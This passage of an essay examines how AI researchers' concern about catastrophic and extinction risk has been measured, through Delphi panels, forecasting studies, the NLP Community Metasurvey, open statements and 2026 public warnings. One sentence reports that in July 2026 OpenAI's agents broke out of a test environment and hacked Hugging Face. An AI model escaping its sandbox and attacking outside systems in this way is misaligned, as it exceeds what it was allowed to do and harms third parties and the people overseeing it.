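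Treating the new figure as a shift in opinion would require knowing whether respondents could choose the current pace, who received the invitation, how many replied and who paid for the survey. Opinion may well have moved, given how much AI has advanced since 2023. But Sandle presents unease about the pace as "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", and the 2023 and 2024 surveys had already found it beyond such a group.

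### Panels of experts

Some recent studies question a panel of chosen experts instead of surveying the field broadly. In 2026, researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published a Delphi study of 272 international experts. In a Delphi study, participants answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. According to MIT Sloan, the experts assessed each risk under two scenarios and put catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. Their examples included people using AI to design bioweapons, as well as AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones.

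Experts can consider a risk intolerable and still think it improbable. If the highest tolerable chance of catastrophe were one in ten thousand, an estimate of 1% would be a hundred times over the limit, but an expert who gave it would still think catastrophe very unlikely. The finding is therefore compatible with the ESPAI medians but can't confirm them. The term "international experts" also covers more than AI researchers, and organisers of Delphi panels usually pick people for their knowledge of the subject, here AI risk, so such a panel is a poor guide to how common concern is among people who publish at machine learning conferences. Participants also see the group's view between rounds and may move towards it, which makes their answers less private in one respect.

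The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* instead had experts estimate the danger separately for slow and rapid AI progress. Their forecasts of a deadly global catastrophe involving AI were about five times higher for rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the study's threshold of killing 10% of the world's population, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

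This suggests another reason a single probability of extinction is hard to interpret. Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. One thinks rapid progress has an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. Their overall estimates are then 4.2% and 1.8%. In an ordinary survey, their only disagreement, which is about the speed of progress, would look like a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

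## What researchers think their colleagues believe, and what they say in public

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports on the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Unlike the surveys described so far, it asked researchers what they thought their colleagues would answer. It ran in May and June 2022, several months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

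### Guessing what colleagues think

Respondents read statements and chose whether to agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could say that a question was badly posed or that they didn't know enough. The team left those answers out of the percentages. After each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree at least weakly, picking one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team counted each guess as the midpoint of its range, so 20–40% became 30%.

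Researchers counted as active if they had published at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of the 6,323 who qualified, 327 (about 5%) replied.

The first four statements below are about AGI and major risks. The fifth is about *scaling*, which means giving existing techniques more computing power and data.

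| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess | Error in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | 2 points too low |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | None |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | 16 points too low |
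| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | 1 point too high |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | 30 points too high |

On average, respondents' guesses about how many colleagues were concerned about catastrophe were off by one point. That is well within the margin of error, so these answers give no sign that NLP researchers underestimated how many colleagues shared the concern. They did underestimate how many expected AI to transform society, but people can expect a transformation without fearing it. They also overestimated their colleagues' pessimism about NLP. On average, they guessed that 71% expected the field's future effect on the world to be good, when 87% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have been overrepresented in public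 discussion.

The misperception was large on the scaling question, where respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling as a cure-all, when only about one in six did. At the time, companies were publishing impressive results from larger and larger models, and Michael and colleagues suspect that the excitement about these results did not reflect what most of the field thought. A vocal minority apparently made its view seem much more common than it was.

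Michael and colleagues also raise another possible explanation, that people who don't know what others think tend to guess near the middle. Their guesses would average about 50%, which is close to the right answer on the two AGI questions but far from it on scaling. The accurate guesses about AGI may therefore be partly luck, and the inaccurate guess about scaling may partly reflect ignorance rather than a firm false belief.

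The guess about catastrophe is more informative, because 37% is clearly below the middle. Respondents seem to have known that this was a minority view. But unsure respondents who guessed near 50% could have raised the average and hidden a mild underestimate by the rest. If a quarter of respondents had no idea and picked the middle range, the others would have guessed about 33% on average.

Individuals can also guess badly even when their average is accurate. In the earlier, longer version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report that the average miss across the whole survey ranged from 18.5 percentage points for respondents who were "slightly confident" in their guesses to 20.9 for those who were "completely confident". Some researchers probably thought that concern about catastrophe was rare and others that it was normal, and their errors cancelled out. The averages also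 combine the guesses of concerned and unconcerned researchers, so they can't rule out pluralistic ignorance among the concerned.

### What the 36% means

Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably have agreed that it was "plausible", and 23% of respondents both agreed with the statement and expected NLP's future effect to be good. Several respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder. Others disliked the suggestion that AI systems make decisions at all, since people choose how to build and use them.

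The low response rate is a bigger problem. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, and about three-quarters of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter. If people who thought a catastrophe plausible were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share was about 22%, well below the average guess of 37%. If they were half as likely to reply, it was about 53%, well above the guess. The results give no reason to prefer either possibility, so the most natural reading is still that the field's guess was about right.

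### Thin evidence since 2022

No one seems to have published a later metasurvey of AI researchers on risk, so the best evidence on perceived consensus comes from one branch of the field and predates most of the public argument about extinction.

AI Impacts had tried something similar before its first survey closed. Grace (2016), in *Metasurvey*, invited readers of the AI Impacts blog to guess the median answers that machine learning researchers would give. The guesses would have shown what interested outsiders thought researchers believed, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

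The organiser of a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put more than a 10% chance on AI safety failures permanently destroying much of the future's value. On a similar question in the survey, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did. In a thread called *predict responses to the existential risk from ai survey*, one reader erred in the opposite direction, guessing a median of around 5% when it was 20%. These are only two people's guesses about a very small group, but both knew the subject well.

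In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This doesn't measure perceived consensus among researchers, because the question didn't mention colleagues. Respondents may have been thinking of the public or politicians, and may have considered their own concerns well informed.

The answer could still help explain why some worried researchers stay silent. A researcher who expects colleagues to attribute such worries to ignorance has a reason not to voice them.

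### Two statements

The Center for AI Safety wrote its 2023 statement partly because people found it hard to voice concerns about extreme risks. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note in *The Problem* that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. With these signatories, a junior researcher could no longer assume that only cranks talked about extinction. But the statement gives no probability, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it on the grounds that even a small risk deserves attention.

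In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. They wrote that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

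This request is modest, because the signatories asked only that a slowdown be made possible, not that anyone slow down yet. The statement never mentions extinction, and the signatories' personal comments raise different concerns. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Dawn Song of Meta wrote about AI agents that find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Someone could sign because they worry about cyberattacks and still think the idea of human extinction is absurd.

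John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A public list suits this purpose better than an anonymous survey because the signatories can see who else has signed. In this case, support for having a way to slow down became common knowledge, but it remained unclear how likely the signatories thought a catastrophe was.

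akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures in a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list saved on 28 July, of which 267 (24%) were anonymous. That is a notable share for such a mild request, especially since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed by name. The anonymous signatories may have feared for their careers, but they may also have wanted to avoid reporters or online abuse, or simply preferred privacy.

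The list is also a poor sample of AI researchers. Anthropic employees provided 533 of the 1,134 signatures, compared with 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, both much larger companies. The signatories included recruiters and sales staff as well as scientists.

### The warnings of September 2026

Less than two months later, some of the people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* were much blunter. Its named signatories included Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September prompted the wave of warnings, and Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and replied to Coxon the next day. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic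 Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also thought current risks were low.

In Hubinger's public reply, the 10% is his own belief. The "we" is a claim about what colleagues believe, and he works mostly with people who chose a career in AI safety.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and another named signatory, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, and called that "ridiculously high". Nanda said this in one of a series of videos by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In another, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer or leave everyone dead. Reuters described the videos in a report that The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

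In November, Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

These estimates are high but not far from what researchers had said anonymously. In the 2023 ESPAI, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the question. Most of the ESPAI questions set no deadline, though, so 10% within a decade is more alarming than 10% at any time, and 10% within a year is far more so.

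### Hidden fear or new fear

If researchers were hiding their fears, the most likely reasons would be concerns about their careers, employers and reputations. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic because the community doesn't seem to value it and reviewers might reject the paper. They use the example to illustrate how mistaken beliefs about colleagues could do harm, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

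The evidence about employers comes mostly from people who have already decided to speak. Employees in the Palisade videos said that AI companies celebrate staff who build new models more than those who urge caution. This would discourage some people from speaking up, but much less than a threat of dismissal would. At Anthropic, employees could even feel pressure to express concern. Reuters reported that the company planned to warn investors in its share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee there who thinks the danger is exaggerated might keep quiet, and such preference falsification can make a group look more worried than it is.

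Reputation is perhaps the most plausible reason. In the discussion of the 2021 survey, one participant said that a person who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it likely sounds like a prophet of doom. Participants also mentioned fear of causing a panic and the effort of defending an unusual opinion to everyone who asks about it. Zeteo published Coxon's complaint that senior people soften their language for the press, which fits this explanation.

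However, several of the people who spoke up in 2026 described changing their minds. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote about wondering "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and being unsure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Christiano "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock".

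Researchers had reasons to change their minds. AI had improved sharply since late 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In November, *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI "no longer" believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Axios based its report on more than two dozen sources. This fear was about new models, so the employees can't have been hiding it before those models existed.

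Others had never hidden their concern. Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, and in 2022 Michael and colleagues cited a 2019 paper led by Hubinger for reasons to fear an AI catastrophe. The plain language and the number were new in September. That supports a milder version of Coxon's claim, that people known to be worried had been choosing their words carefully. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who took part in the Palisade project, seemed to accept some responsibility for this, telling Reuters that "it's on me and the rest of the field to be direct".

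Self-selection makes this evidence hard to generalise from. Palisade collected testimony from people who wanted to warn the public, and reporters looked for dramatic replies to Coxon. A researcher who put the risk at 0.1% had little reason to post about it that week and was unlikely to make the news.

### Anonymous and named estimates

If fear of looking foolish makes people lower their public estimates of the risk, anonymous estimates should tend to be higher. The 2021 survey seemed at first to fit this. Its organiser sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimates of the chance of a drastic loss of the future's value were 20% because of too little technical safety research and 30% because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

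One commenter, who kept a database of published estimates, found that the 2021 survey's estimates ranked about fourth highest out of fifteen. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2016 ESPAI, had produced notably lower figures. If anonymity had raised the 2021 estimates, it should have raised those as well. The commenter concluded that the fear of seeming weird didn't explain the pattern, and suspected that something about the 2021 survey had attracted pessimists or encouraged high answers.

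The comparison is rough because the surveys reached different people and defined the bad outcome differently. Its subjects also worked on AI risk, among colleagues who took the subject seriously, so they may have had less to fear from giving a high number than an ordinary machine learning researcher would. Another participant in the discussion admitted to unintentionally giving lower probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. Individuals can feel this pressure even if a comparison of fifteen estimates doesn't show it.

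Comparing two estimates from the same person avoids some of these problems. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. They also quote him as saying in 2024, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". The second figure has no deadline, which may account for part of the gap. Hinton may also have thought that advice to a government should take other experts' opinions into account. But he gave both figures in public, under his own name, so the estimate a researcher gives publicly can depend a good deal on the intended audience.
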